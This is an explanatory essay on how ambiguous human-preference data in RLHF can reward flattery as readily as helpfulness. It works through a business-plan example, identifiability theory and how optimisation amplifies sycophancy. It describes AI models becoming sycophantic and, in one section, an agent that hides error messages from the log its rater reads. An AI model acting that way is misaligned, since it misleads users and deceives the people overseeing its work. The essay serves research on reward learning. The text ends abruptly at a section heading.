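# Ambiguous preference data and the inference of what human approval rewards

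## How approval becomes a reward and where the ambiguity enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on records of what people approved of. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a test, such as whether an explanation is clear or a piece of advice sensible. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer. Models trained this way can become sycophantic, meaning that they agree with, praise or validate the user even when doing so is inaccurate or shows poor judgement. One explanation is that the people comparing answers reward flattery. A less obvious one is that they may reward only good answers, but good answers are so often pleasing that the model could learn either to answer well or to please.

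### The training pipeline

A preference signal is any record of which output people, or some other grader, approved of. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows several forms of this signal, including side-by-side comparisons by annotators, tests in which ChatGPT users see two answers at once, and the thumbs-up button under a single answer. Whatever scale the rater used, almost everyone trains on pairs, with one answer chosen and one rejected.

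*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the OpenAI pipeline that much later work follows. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to label data. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on some 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that predicts approval. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its answers to about 31,000 prompts scored higher. In this last step the reward model's scores replaced human labels, even for kinds of answer that no rater had compared.

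The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are their scores, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. The function σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give σ(0) = 0.5. A lead of 2 points gives A an 88% chance of being picked, and a deficit of 2 points gives it 12%. In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert derives the formula by assigning each answer a positive strength and setting P to A's share of their combined strength; writing each strength as e^r produces the sigmoid. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

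Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to lower the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), a penalty that shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. This expression does not include the rater's reasons for the choice.

The language model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible answer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained the policy to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the base policy, the model as it stood before optimisation. They included the penalty in part because a policy that drifts far enough produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. A weaker penalty means greater optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training pushes the policy towards high-scoring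 answers.

Two shortcuts are common. Best-of-N selection draws N answers from the unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

### A running example

Suppose users show an assistant their business plans. One user wants to run a bicycle-repair van in a town without a repair shop, and twelve local firms have already signed up. A rater compares two answers and picks the one that warmly tells her the plan is strong over a grudging one that misses its strengths. Across thousands of similarly good plans, raters prefer warm praise to a grudging reply 88% of the time.

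Every one of these labels fits both the rule "say what is true and useful" and the rule "say what pleases", so the data cannot distinguish between them. Consider a simple reward model, r = a·h + b·p, in which a is the weight on helpfulness and b the weight on pleasing. Let h be 1 if an answer gives a sound verdict on the plan and 0 otherwise, and let p be 1 if the answer pleases the user and 0 otherwise. For a good plan, warm praise has h = 1 and p = 1, and the grudging reply has 0 for both. Praise therefore scores a + b higher, and any two weights that add up to 2 reproduce the 88% exactly.

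A user plans to put his savings into an ice-cream kiosk on a beach that closes every summer. Praise would please him (h = 0, p = 1) and a frank warning would help him (h = 1, p = 0). Praise therefore scores b − a more than the warning, so the weights now determine which response scores higher.

| Weights | Good plan: praise beats a grudging reply | Bad plan: praise beats a frank warning |
|---|---|---|
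| a = 2, b = 0 (helpfulness only) | 88% | 12% |
| a = 1, b = 1 (equal parts) | 88% | 50% |
| a = 0, b = 2 (pleasing only) | 88% | 88% |

Training data are ambiguous when two or more rules of behaviour fit them about equally well but differ on other inputs. A prompt on which the rules call for different answers, such as the bad plan, is a separating case. Reward models fit the data about equally well when their average penalties, as described above, are about equal, and they differ when they rank some pair of answers in opposite orders. Two reward models whose scores differ only by a constant do not create ambiguity, since they rank all answers the same way.

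Ambiguity in this sense is a property of the whole dataset, so it can exist even when each comparison is clear and every rater agrees on it. It does no harm as long as users bring only good plans. Problems start when a bad plan appears among the unlabelled prompts in the last training step, because the reward model still scores each answer, and training shifts the policy toward the answers that score higher.

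### Confounding, biased labels, disagreement and random error

Complaints about preference data tend to run four conditions together. Gathering more data of the same kind cures only one of them, random error.

In the example so far, helpfulness and pleasantness are confounded features, meaning that they rise and fall together in the data. The labels are right, so a careful reviewer would not change any of them. Adding ten times as many good plans would not change the middle column of the table or provide anything to fix the right-hand one.

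Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, built the same situation for a simulated robot arm. Their synthetic labels always favoured handling the larger of two cubes, and during training the larger cube in any given task always had the same colour. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model for the picking task ranked 98% of new pairs correctly when the cubes kept their training colours, but only 54%, barely better than guessing, when the researchers swapped the colours. When the input was a camera image instead of a list of the cubes' properties, the figures were 83% and 17%, and the second is so far below chance that the model was plainly relying on colour.

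In a version with two tasks, increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised the ordinary reward model from 57% to 69% on colour-swapped picking. Part of that gain may come from the design, since the larger cube was red in one task and blue in the other, which loosens the tie between colour and size when one model learns both. Stating the reason with each label ("the cube is larger") helped more, and the researchers' best method reached 91% with 2,000 comparisons.

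Features of text seldom coincide perfectly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that nothing can disentangle features that do, and then measure the milder case. They generated labels from a known rule, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied how closely the two went together in the training pairs. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the familiar sort hardly moved, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the correlation ran the other way it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. More data would help here in principle, because some of the new pairs would be separating cases, but it would help slowly. (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar keep the word "confounding" for something else, a user's private aims shaping both the prompts he writes and the answers he prefers.)

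Biased labels are a separate problem from ambiguous ones. Suppose that raters do see the beach kiosk, and that 70 in 100 of them choose the praise. The data now contain the separating case, so they are no longer ambiguous about it, but they favor the wrong answer. The best-fitting scores put praise ahead of the warning by log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and a million more labels from the same raters would only make that estimate more precise. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) assume unlimited comparisons and an unrestricted reward model, and a bias in the raters' choices still carries over into the reward. They suggest that raters might choose this way because the agreeable answer may feel kinder or because they may share the user's mistake. Finding out how often real raters do so requires auditing the labels.

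Checking the trained model with the same raters who supplied the labels will not expose the problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) acknowledges that success in its own evaluation, which relied on the same labelers, "does not show that those human evaluations capture what we really care about".

Raters can also disagree without anyone being wrong. For example, a nervous founder might share a decent plan with one weak point. 60% of raters might think she needs encouragement first, while 40% think she needs to hear about the weak point in the first line. Adding raters from the same population will measure this split more precisely but will not resolve the disagreement. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience as signal, and uses "noise" only for unwanted variation that hides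 the true label.

Such splits are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers, and found that raters diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Most of the divergence came from taste or unclear requests, and the most frequent cause was the preferred length of an answer. Errors that some raters notice and others miss contributed to 14% and 24% of the cases examined by hand. A Bradley–Terry model should give a pair a small gap in score when raters are divided. In the paper's tests, however, standard reward models gave divided pairs gaps similar to those for pairs on which raters agreed, so the reward barely reflected the minority view.

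The remaining possibility is random error, as when a tired rater means to click on the warm answer to the bicycle-van plan but clicks on the other. If one label in ten flips by accident, the share of choices for praise drops from 88% to about 80% and the fitted lead shrinks from 2 to about 1.4, but praise still ranks higher. The standard error of that share is about 4 percentage points with 100 labels and 0.4 with 10,000, so the correct order of the two answers becomes clearer as labels accumulate.

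Annotators probably mislabel more often when two answers are close in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators this way, with the chance of a correct label rising along a sigmoid as the quality gap widens. A wrong label also does the least harm when the answers are nearly tied. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) randomly swaps chosen and rejected answers and reports that moderate noise of this kind had no significant effect on reward-model performance.

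In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) state that rater errors cancel out only if they are independent across raters and over time and centre on a stable preference. They hypothesise, but have not yet tested, that sustained strain at work moves many raters' judgements in the same direction. If it does, the result is bias, even if each lapse looks like fatigue.

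Agreement rates, the usual check on label quality, do not distinguish between these conditions. Stiennon and colleagues report that their researchers agreed with one another on the better summary 73% of the time, and that labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Either honest differences of taste or mistakes could explain the disagreement. Even perfect agreement would not rule out confounding, because when a plan is good, every rater can choose the warm answer for good reasons.

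### What "inferring" means here

In this setting, saying that a model "infers" what people want from their approval means that the fitting process ends on a particular function. The process starts from a set of parameters, usually those of a language model already trained on a large amount of text. It repeatedly computes the penalty on a batch of pairs and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Nobody tells the model to flatter or to help, and it need not reason about why raters chose as they did or contain any account of their reasons. Whether some models do come to reason about what their grader rewards is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

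When many functions fit equally well, the penalty cannot select among them, so the result depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner settle on one rule among several that fit its data, including what it picked up in pretraining. The small reward model above shows one form of it. On good plans a and b always enter as a sum, so each step of fitting changes both by the same amount, and the difference between them stays where it started. A model that begins at a = 1, b = 0 ends at 1.5 and 0.5, and on a bad plan it gives praise a 27% chance of being preferred to the warning. A model that begins at a = 0, b = 1 fits the same labels equally well, but it ends at 0.5 and 1.5 and gives praise a 73% chance.

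The starting point also matters in real networks, though they are far less tidy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how often SmolLM3 3B, a small open model, validated the user in its answers to open-ended questions at successive stages of training. The rate was 81% after the imitation stage, before any preference training, and 76% after the preference stage, so in that model, at least, the habit was present before preference training began. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that preference data can also instil sycophancy. Under DPO, sycophancy grew with the number of randomly drawn pairs, roughly in step with how well the model learned the preferences, and it took at least 75,000 pairs to reach the level of the fully trained model. The effect was spread so thinly over the data that simple filtering could not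 readily remove it.

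## What comparisons can and cannot determine

In the bicycle-van example, the labels determine only the sum of the two weights, a + b = 2. The pairs (a, b) = (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) fit the labels equally well, and so do stranger ones such as (3, −1), which penalises pleasing answers.

In the ice-cream kiosk example, the reward for honest criticism is higher than the reward for flattery by a − b. Criticism wins 98% of the time when (a, b) is (3, −1), and 88%, 50% and 12% of the time under the other three pairs. For any figure between 0 and 100%, there is a reward that fits the labels perfectly and produces it.

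### Changing the answer without changing a label

Training still ends on one pair of weights. A common default among equally good fits is the pair with the smallest a² + b², and in this model gradient descent starting from zero reaches it. When a + b = 2, that pair is (1, 1), and criticism of the kiosk wins half the time.

Suppose that the number standing for "pleasing" varies twice as much as the number standing for "helpful", so that a pleasing answer counts as 2 instead of 1, while the answers, raters and labels stay the same. The training pairs now require a + 2b = 2, and the smallest weights that fit are (0.4, 0.8). The score for criticism minus the score for flattery is 0.4 − 2 × 0.8 = −1.2, so criticism wins only 23% of the time. If helpfulness had the wider range instead, criticism would win 77% of the time. A feature that varies more can account for the labels with a smaller weight,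 so a bias towards small weights favours features that vary a lot.

In a neural network, these ranges depend on how far the internal numbers move between a warm answer and a cold one, or between a sound verdict and an unsound one. Nobody sets the ranges by hand, and pretraining strongly influences them. Warmth shows in nearly every sentence of an answer, whereas the soundness of a verdict on a business plan may depend on a single fact about a beach. Pleasing could plausibly have the wider range, but a model with two weights can't establish that about real networks.

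Trained networks do make errors of this general kind. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated robot that had to feed a patient with a spoon. The researchers generated 52,326 comparisons from a known reward, so the labels were sound. Most runs approached the mouth from the front, so being close to the mouth correlated with being far forward. The fitted reward ranked 97.6% of unseen pairs correctly, but it gave extra credit for carrying the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. A policy that optimised it succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. In an itch-scratching task, the fitted reward ranked 93% of unseen pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded in 1% of attempts, compared with 97% for the true reward. Accuracy on held-out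 pairs did not reveal the problem because those pairs came from the same source as the training pairs and had the same gaps.

### What a separating case is worth

A comparison on the kiosk can distinguish "help" (2, 0) from "please" (0, 2). When a rater chooses the criticism, the odds of "help" against "please" rise by a factor of 0.88/0.12, about 7.4. The natural logarithm of that factor is 2, so the choice supplies 2 nats (natural-logarithm units) of evidence for "help". A choice of praise supplies 2 nats for "please". If a share q of raters choose criticism, the average net evidence for "help" is 2q − 2(1 − q), or 4q − 2, nats per case.

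| Share of raters choosing honest criticism | Average evidence per case for "help" over "please" | Odds after ten cases at that average |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | +1.5 nats | 4 million to 1 for "help" |
| 70% | +0.8 nats | 3,000 to 1 for "help" |
| 50% | 0 | even |
| 30% | −0.8 nats | 3,000 to 1 for "please" |
| 12% | −1.5 nats | 4 million to 1 for "please" |

Good plans add nothing to this calculation, however many there are. An even split on bad plans doesn't distinguish "help" from "please", but it favours the mixed reward (1, 1) over both by about 0.43 nats a case. Mixed rewards are generally harder to rule out. If raters choose criticism 88% of the time, reaching odds of 99 to 1 for "help" over "please" requires about three cases, while reaching the same odds for "help" over (1, 1) requires about fourteen.

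An ideal reasoner, who keeps every candidate rule in mind and updates the odds with each label, could therefore tell the rules apart from just ten separating cases among 100,000 pairs. Training a network on the same pairs lowers the average penalty over the whole dataset. The 15 nats of evidence that the reasoner adds up are thus divided by 100,000, so moving from "please" to "help" lowers the average by only 0.00015. That average can't fall below about 0.37, since raters go against the majority 12% of the time.

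In the two-weight model, only the separating pairs change the difference a − b during training. If they make up one pair in ten thousand, their effect on a − b is about ten thousand times weaker than the effect of training on a + b for the same size of error, so training that stops when the penalty levels off leaves the difference close to its starting value. A large network can also fit the ten separating pairs without changing its general rule, by using a feature peculiar to them, such as the word "beach". Repeating these pairs or giving them more weight would strengthen their effect on a − b.

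Measurements on trained models are consistent with this, though they do not track training step by step. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a correlation of 0.63 between truthfulness and instruction-following in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of scored answers. In their experiment on correlated features, reward models trained with a similar correlation, 0.6, correctly ranked 67.8% of pairs like those in training and 59.7% of pairs where the correlation was reversed. They call the shortfall a statistical problem because unlimited data of this kind would have removed it.

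Real separating cases often provide less than 1.5 nats of evidence, and sometimes they favor the opposite conclusion. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) graded how strongly the answers in three preference datasets validated the user, and sorted the pairs by whether the user's claim was valid. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, they report that raters chose the more validating answer more often than the less validating one by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public site vote on answers, and by 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers judged answers for Anthropic. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose the less validating answer more often, by 2.3 points.

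If the less validating answer is the helpful one and each choice provides 2 nats of evidence, the average pair supplies about 0.47 nats towards "please" in Chatbot Arena, 0.07 towards "please" in HH-RLHF and 0.05 towards "help" in Community Alignment. The conversion is crude, because an answer can be less validating without being more useful, but it suggests that data can include separating cases and still support the wrong conclusion.

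### What unlimited comparisons would settle

If raters compared every pair of answers to every prompt an unlimited number of times, inverting the sigmoid would turn each observed share into a difference in reward, so that 88% becomes 2 and 50% becomes 0. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which this works. The recorded choice must be the one the rater would make on that pair. Nothing unrecorded may influence both which pairs people see and how they choose, and every combination of prompt and answers must have some chance of appearing. No dataset can meet that last condition for all possible texts, so they require only that every combination of the features that matter has some chance of appearing, but a dataset of good plans doesn't meet even this weaker condition.

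Under these conditions, comparisons determine rewards up to an additive constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. The constant does not change what training produces, because the policy only chooses among answers to the same prompt. In the idealised formula that Shapira and colleagues use, each answer's base probability is multiplied by an exponential of its reward and then rescaled, so the constant cancels. But a reward of 6 on one prompt and 3 on another does not show which answer is better, and comparing two useless answers does not show that both are useless.

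Whether leftover ambiguity does harm depends on what the reward is used for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) makes this precise by grouping rewards according to the data they would generate and, separately, according to the result they lead to in use, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that generate the same data also lead to the same result.

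In tasks with many steps, the amount that unlimited comparisons can reveal about the reward depends on what raters compare. If they compare all possible stretches of behaviour, and their errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur. If they compare only complete runs from the start, reward can still move between steps without affecting the comparisons, provided that every run's total changes by the same amount. Such shifts don't change which policy is best. Comparing complete runs also doesn't determine the rewards for situations that no run can reach.

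A rater who never errs is less informative than one who sometimes does, because her choices reveal which of two runs is better but not by how much. If raters had chosen warm praise for the bicycle van every time, the labels would have shown only that a + b is positive. The 12% of contrary choices make it possible to estimate a + b at 2. Skalse and colleagues caution that inferring the size of a preference from errors depends heavily on the errors having the assumed form.

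The assumed form of the preference model includes what people judge, as well as the size of their errors. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two accounts of how people judge part of a task. The usual account is that they add up the rewards collected during it, and the alternative is that they judge regret, meaning how far the decisions fell short of the best ones available. The usual account favours a car speeding towards a brick wall, which has lost no reward yet, over a car that swerves away and gets scraped, though most people would presumably favour the second.

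Knox and colleagues prove that if raters choose by regret, infinitely many comparisons identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. If raters choose by summed reward, the comparisons can fail to do this, for instance when the raters make no errors. Regret also predicted the human participants' choices better than summed reward did. The two accounts agree on complete runs that start from the same point and involve no chance, so the choice between them matters less for single answers to a prompt than for agents that people judge partway through a task.

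These guarantees do not cover cases that nobody has compared. Skalse and colleagues observe that if a reward is learned in one environment and used in another where very different situations are reachable, the result depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias. Theorems about finite data have the same limit in another form. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that reward estimates converge in a semi-norm, a measure of distance that can be zero between two different rewards. If the data contain only good plans, (2, 0) and (0, 2) score every training pair alike, so a distance of this sort between them is zero, and an estimate can be perfect by that measure but wrong about every kiosk. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives lower bounds showing that its coverage condition, or something like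 it, is necessary.

Both papers favour cautious policies, which do well even under unfavourable rewards that the data leave plausible. In the running example, if neither weight is negative, praise for the kiosk and a blunt warning could each score anything from 0 to 2. A warning tactful enough to please the man scores 2 under every candidate reward, so a cautious policy would give that one. If no such answer exists, praise and the blunt warning both score 0 in the worst case, so caution gives no reason to choose either.

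### Raters who err, differ or see only part

Even if comparisons covered every case, they would only record what raters choose. Inferring what raters want from those choices also requires an account of how people choose, which the choices alone can't provide. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behaviour into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is the process that turns wants into actions, including any mistakes it makes.

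A rater who picks praise for the kiosk may want useful answers but be swayed by warmth. She may want to be pleased and choose flawlessly. Or she may dislike being pleased and reliably pick what she dislikes. All three readings predict the same choice. According to the paper's first theorem, any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is trivial, since a planner may ignore the reward and output the behaviour.

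Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest reading does not resolve the ambiguity, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a reading. Any reading has to reproduce the person's behaviour, and "She wants whatever she does" adds almost nothing to a description of that behaviour, so it is about as short as a reading can be. The perverse reading is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so simplicity barely distinguishes a reward from its opposite.

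They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible reading is much longer than the degenerate ones. Their reasons are that it would have to specify the strength of a great many biases, that cultures and individuals differ over what counts as a mistake, and that long efforts to write down a general rule have failed. I find nothing in the theorems that could replace this argument, and it is the weaker half of the case.

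The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people more often choose what they value more. This rules out the possibility that people systematically choose what they value less, but it also treats every systematic mistake as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this type normative, because no observation of behaviour can establish them.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result about a user who learns by trial and error. She repeatedly picks among options with unknown success rates, and an observer sees her picks but never the outcomes. Suppose she mistakes half of all failures for successes, and two options succeed 60% and 20% of the time. To her they seem to succeed 80% and 60% of the time. Her picks then follow the same pattern as those of a user who perceives outcomes correctly and whose options actually have those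 success rates, so no test based on picks alone can reliably tell the two users apart.

Intervening can help an observer detect a user's bias if the bias depends on what the user already believes. If the observer makes the user's favourite option fail repeatedly, a user who sees outcomes accurately will abandon it, while one with strong confirmation bias will keep choosing it. The same test may not reveal the bias if the user misperceives outcomes in a fixed way, regardless of beliefs. The model is also simplified, and comparing two texts differs from learning which option gives better outcomes.

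Differences between raters cause another kind of loss. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but does not reach the reward model, such as the rater's identity or instructions. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of contests it wins.

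Their example is a chatbot for college applicants, most from well-off families, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility by reading about it and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant is then worth 3.2 units per user on average, but 80% of comparisons would favor leaving it out, even if the gain were 2,000 units.

No algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are. The ranking will be correct if hidden influences make the value of every answer vary independently and in the same way. Frank warnings may well break that condition. Most people with a doubtful plan never act on it, so a warning only spoils a pleasant moment for them, but it may keep the few who would act from losing their savings.

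The HH-RLHF dataset contains hidden context because raters judged one part of it for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher on 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. Estimating a range of values for each answer and ranking answers by the low end of that range reduced the 25% to 13%, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

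Comparisons do not fully determine such ranges either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a model in which each answer has a mean value and a spread. Adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all means and spreads by the same factor, does not change the model's predicted choices. Knowing how likely each answer is to clear two fixed thresholds resolves this ambiguity, but that requires judgements of single answers as well as comparisons.

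Raters may also not see everything that matters. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), an agent installs software and can keep error messages out of the log that the rater reads. If she takes a log without errors as a good sign, the fitted reward measures how good a run looks to her, and optimising it favours hiding the errors. The paper also proves a general result for cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. Suppose one policy looks best to her but does not perform best, and another performs best but does not look best. Compared with the second, the first must either make her overestimate its results more or sacrifice real performance to keep her from underestimating them.

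Knowing exactly what the rater believes would help, but it would not always be enough to infer the reward. Her choices depend on the average value of the runs that she thinks could have produced what she sees. A successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent diverted the messages, so comparisons determine only a weighted average of the two rewards. A reward that strongly favours diverting the messages can therefore fit every choice she makes. In another of the paper's examples, where the agent may clutter the log to prove that it did its work, her beliefs and choices together do determine how good each run is, up to a constant. With a simulated rater, correcting for her beliefs led to the best policy in three of four settings, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck.

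The same thing can happen with the kiosk. A rater who does not know that the beach closes every summer thinks the plan is good and picks the praise 88% of the time. She wants only sound advice, but each of her labels adds an average of 1.5 nats of evidence for "please".

### Whether this is only Goodman's riddle

Any finite set of data fits many generalisations, which raises the question of whether preference data pose a special problem. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic illustration in the 1950s with the invented colour word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, "help people until 2040 and flatter them afterwards" fits every existing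 preference label as well as "help people" does.

No dataset will ever be unambiguous in that logical sense, but nobody expects ordinary training to produce the 2040 rule by accident. Helping and pleasing are both familiar regularities in human text, and either gives a network an easy way to predict the labels. They call for different responses to everyday prompts, because people often bring bad plans to an assistant. A developer can't inspect future emeralds but can collect comparisons on bad plans this week, count how many such pairs a dataset contains, and tally how raters chose.

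Goodman's riddle is more troublesome when inferring wants from choices. A common answer to the riddle is that "green" is simpler than "grue", and the standard reply is that simplicity depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this applies to their own measure, since a contrived programming language could make any reading of a person the shortest. People at least agree on which description of emeralds is natural, and they can eventually check it by looking. But simplicity in a reasonable language still allows degenerate readings of a person's wants and errors, and observing more choices does not eliminate them. Since people can still judge one another's mistakes, often in similar ways, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that were not learned from observation.

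### Missing coverage and invalid labels

A preference dataset can fail to provide a reward worth optimising in two ways. It may lack coverage, meaning that raters have not compared the answers that would distinguish the competing rules. Or raters may have compared those answers and approved of the worse one, which makes the labels invalid as a guide to what is good for people.

More comparisons of the right kind can fill gaps in coverage. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend constructing pairs in which the researcher controls how features vary, instead of relying on whatever users type. They tested this on a version of HH-RLHF with added synthetic labels. When every helpfulness judgement concerned one type of prompt and every harmlessness judgement another, reward models given the standard to apply were still less than 55% accurate on combinations of prompt type and standard that were missing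 from training. Accuracy rose as the researchers included more of those combinations in the training data.

Invalid labels need a different remedy, such as giving raters more time, tools for checking facts, or a report of how the plan turned out. Lang and colleagues mention combining cheap judgements from partial views with a smaller number of expensive ones from full views. Even a fully informed rater might prefer to hear that the kiosk is a fine idea, and no number of comparisons would show that this preference is wrong.

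Repairing coverage with invalid labels can make a reward model worse. When the two-weight model is trained from zero on good plans alone, with both features on the same scale, its weights end at (1, 1), and criticism of the kiosk wins over praise 50% of the time. Adding many bad plans, on which 70% of raters prefer the praise, fixes a − b at about −0.85 and moves the weights to roughly (0.58, 1.42), so criticism wins only 30% of the time. If the pleasing feature had started with twice the range, the same labels would have raised criticism's win rate from 23% to 30%. In both cases, the final model predicts approval correctly but favors praise of the kiosk.

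## How optimisation enlarges a small tilt towards agreement

If a reward model gives slightly higher scores to praise for a doomed kiosk, the policy trained on it can end up praising the kiosk almost every time. Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens, first for a given reward and then by tracing the reward back to raters' choices. They call an answer sycophantic when it endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied, such as the belief that the kiosk will make money. A policy's sycophancy is the share of its answers to such prompts that endorse the false belief.

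### The policy as a reweighted base policy

The training penalty for drifting from the base policy is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, divided by a number β. A larger β therefore means greater optimisation pressure. If training could give any answer any probability, the best policy for a given prompt would be

π_β(y) = π_base(y) · e^(β·r(y)) / Z

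Here π_base(y) is the probability of answer y under the base policy and r(y) is its score. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised form, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows with its score, so it adds no new answers.

Let g(y) be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Under the new policy the average of g is E[g·e^(βr)]/Z, where E is an average over the base policy's answers. Subtracting the old average, E[g], gives the paper's first theorem:

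change in agreement = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Agreement grows exactly when the covariance is positive, that is, when agreeing answers carry larger weights, on average, than correcting ones. The theorem holds for any bounded measure of behaviour, so g could also measure an answer's length or amount of hedging.

Suppose the base policy tells the kiosk owner 30% of the time that his plan is sound, and each of these answers scores 0.5 higher than any warning. This is a modest lead, since under the Bradley–Terry model it means raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. The odds of agreement start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and reweighting multiplies them by e^(0.5β). At β = 2 the factor is 2.7 and agreement rises to 54%, while at β = 5 the factor is 12.2 and agreement rises to 84%. If the warnings scored 0.5 higher instead, agreement would fall to 14% at β = 2 and 3% at β = 5.

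The result also depends on where the base policy starts:

| Base policy agrees | After training at β = 2 | After training at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 3% | 11% |
| 30% | 54% | 84% |
| 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

For a yes-or-no behaviour the theorem becomes s(1 − s)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where s is the base rate of agreement, m₁ is the average weight e^(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among correcting ones. The factor s(1 − s) is zero when the base policy always or never agrees, because reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification almost disappears when the base policy is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. But it has to be very confident, because a base policy that agrees only 1% of the time agrees eleven times as often at β = 5.

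### Weak pressure, strong pressure and best-of-N

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in agreement is roughly β·s(1 − s) times the amount by which the mean reward for agreeing answers exceeds the mean for correcting ones. In the kiosk example this comes to 0.105β, or about 1 percentage point at β = 0.1. Anyone with a reward model and a sample of answers can compare the two means, so this version of the theorem is easy to test.

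Strong optimisation depends on the highest-scoring answers as well as the means, so it can move agreement in the opposite direction from light optimisation. Suppose that every warning scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and a charming 1% score 3. Warnings have a much higher mean score, and at β = 1 agreement falls from 30% to 16%. At β = 3 the charming answers dominate and agreement rises to 64%. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which rare, excellent corrections reverse an early rise in agreement. A check under light optimisation can therefore be misleading about whether heavy optimisation will raise or lower agreement.

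Best-of-N selection has its own version of the theorem:

change in agreement = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U(y) is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than y. Apart from ties, this formula describes the procedure exactly, unlike the formula for training. It depends only on how answers rank, so the effect of a 0.5 lead depends on how widely scores vary. If every agreeing answer outranks every warning, the best of four answers is a warning only when all four are warnings, so agreement rises from 30% to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. With two answers, it rises to 51%. But if scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, warnings often outrank agreeing answers, and choosing the better of two raises agreement only to 36%.

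### From raters' choices to the tilt

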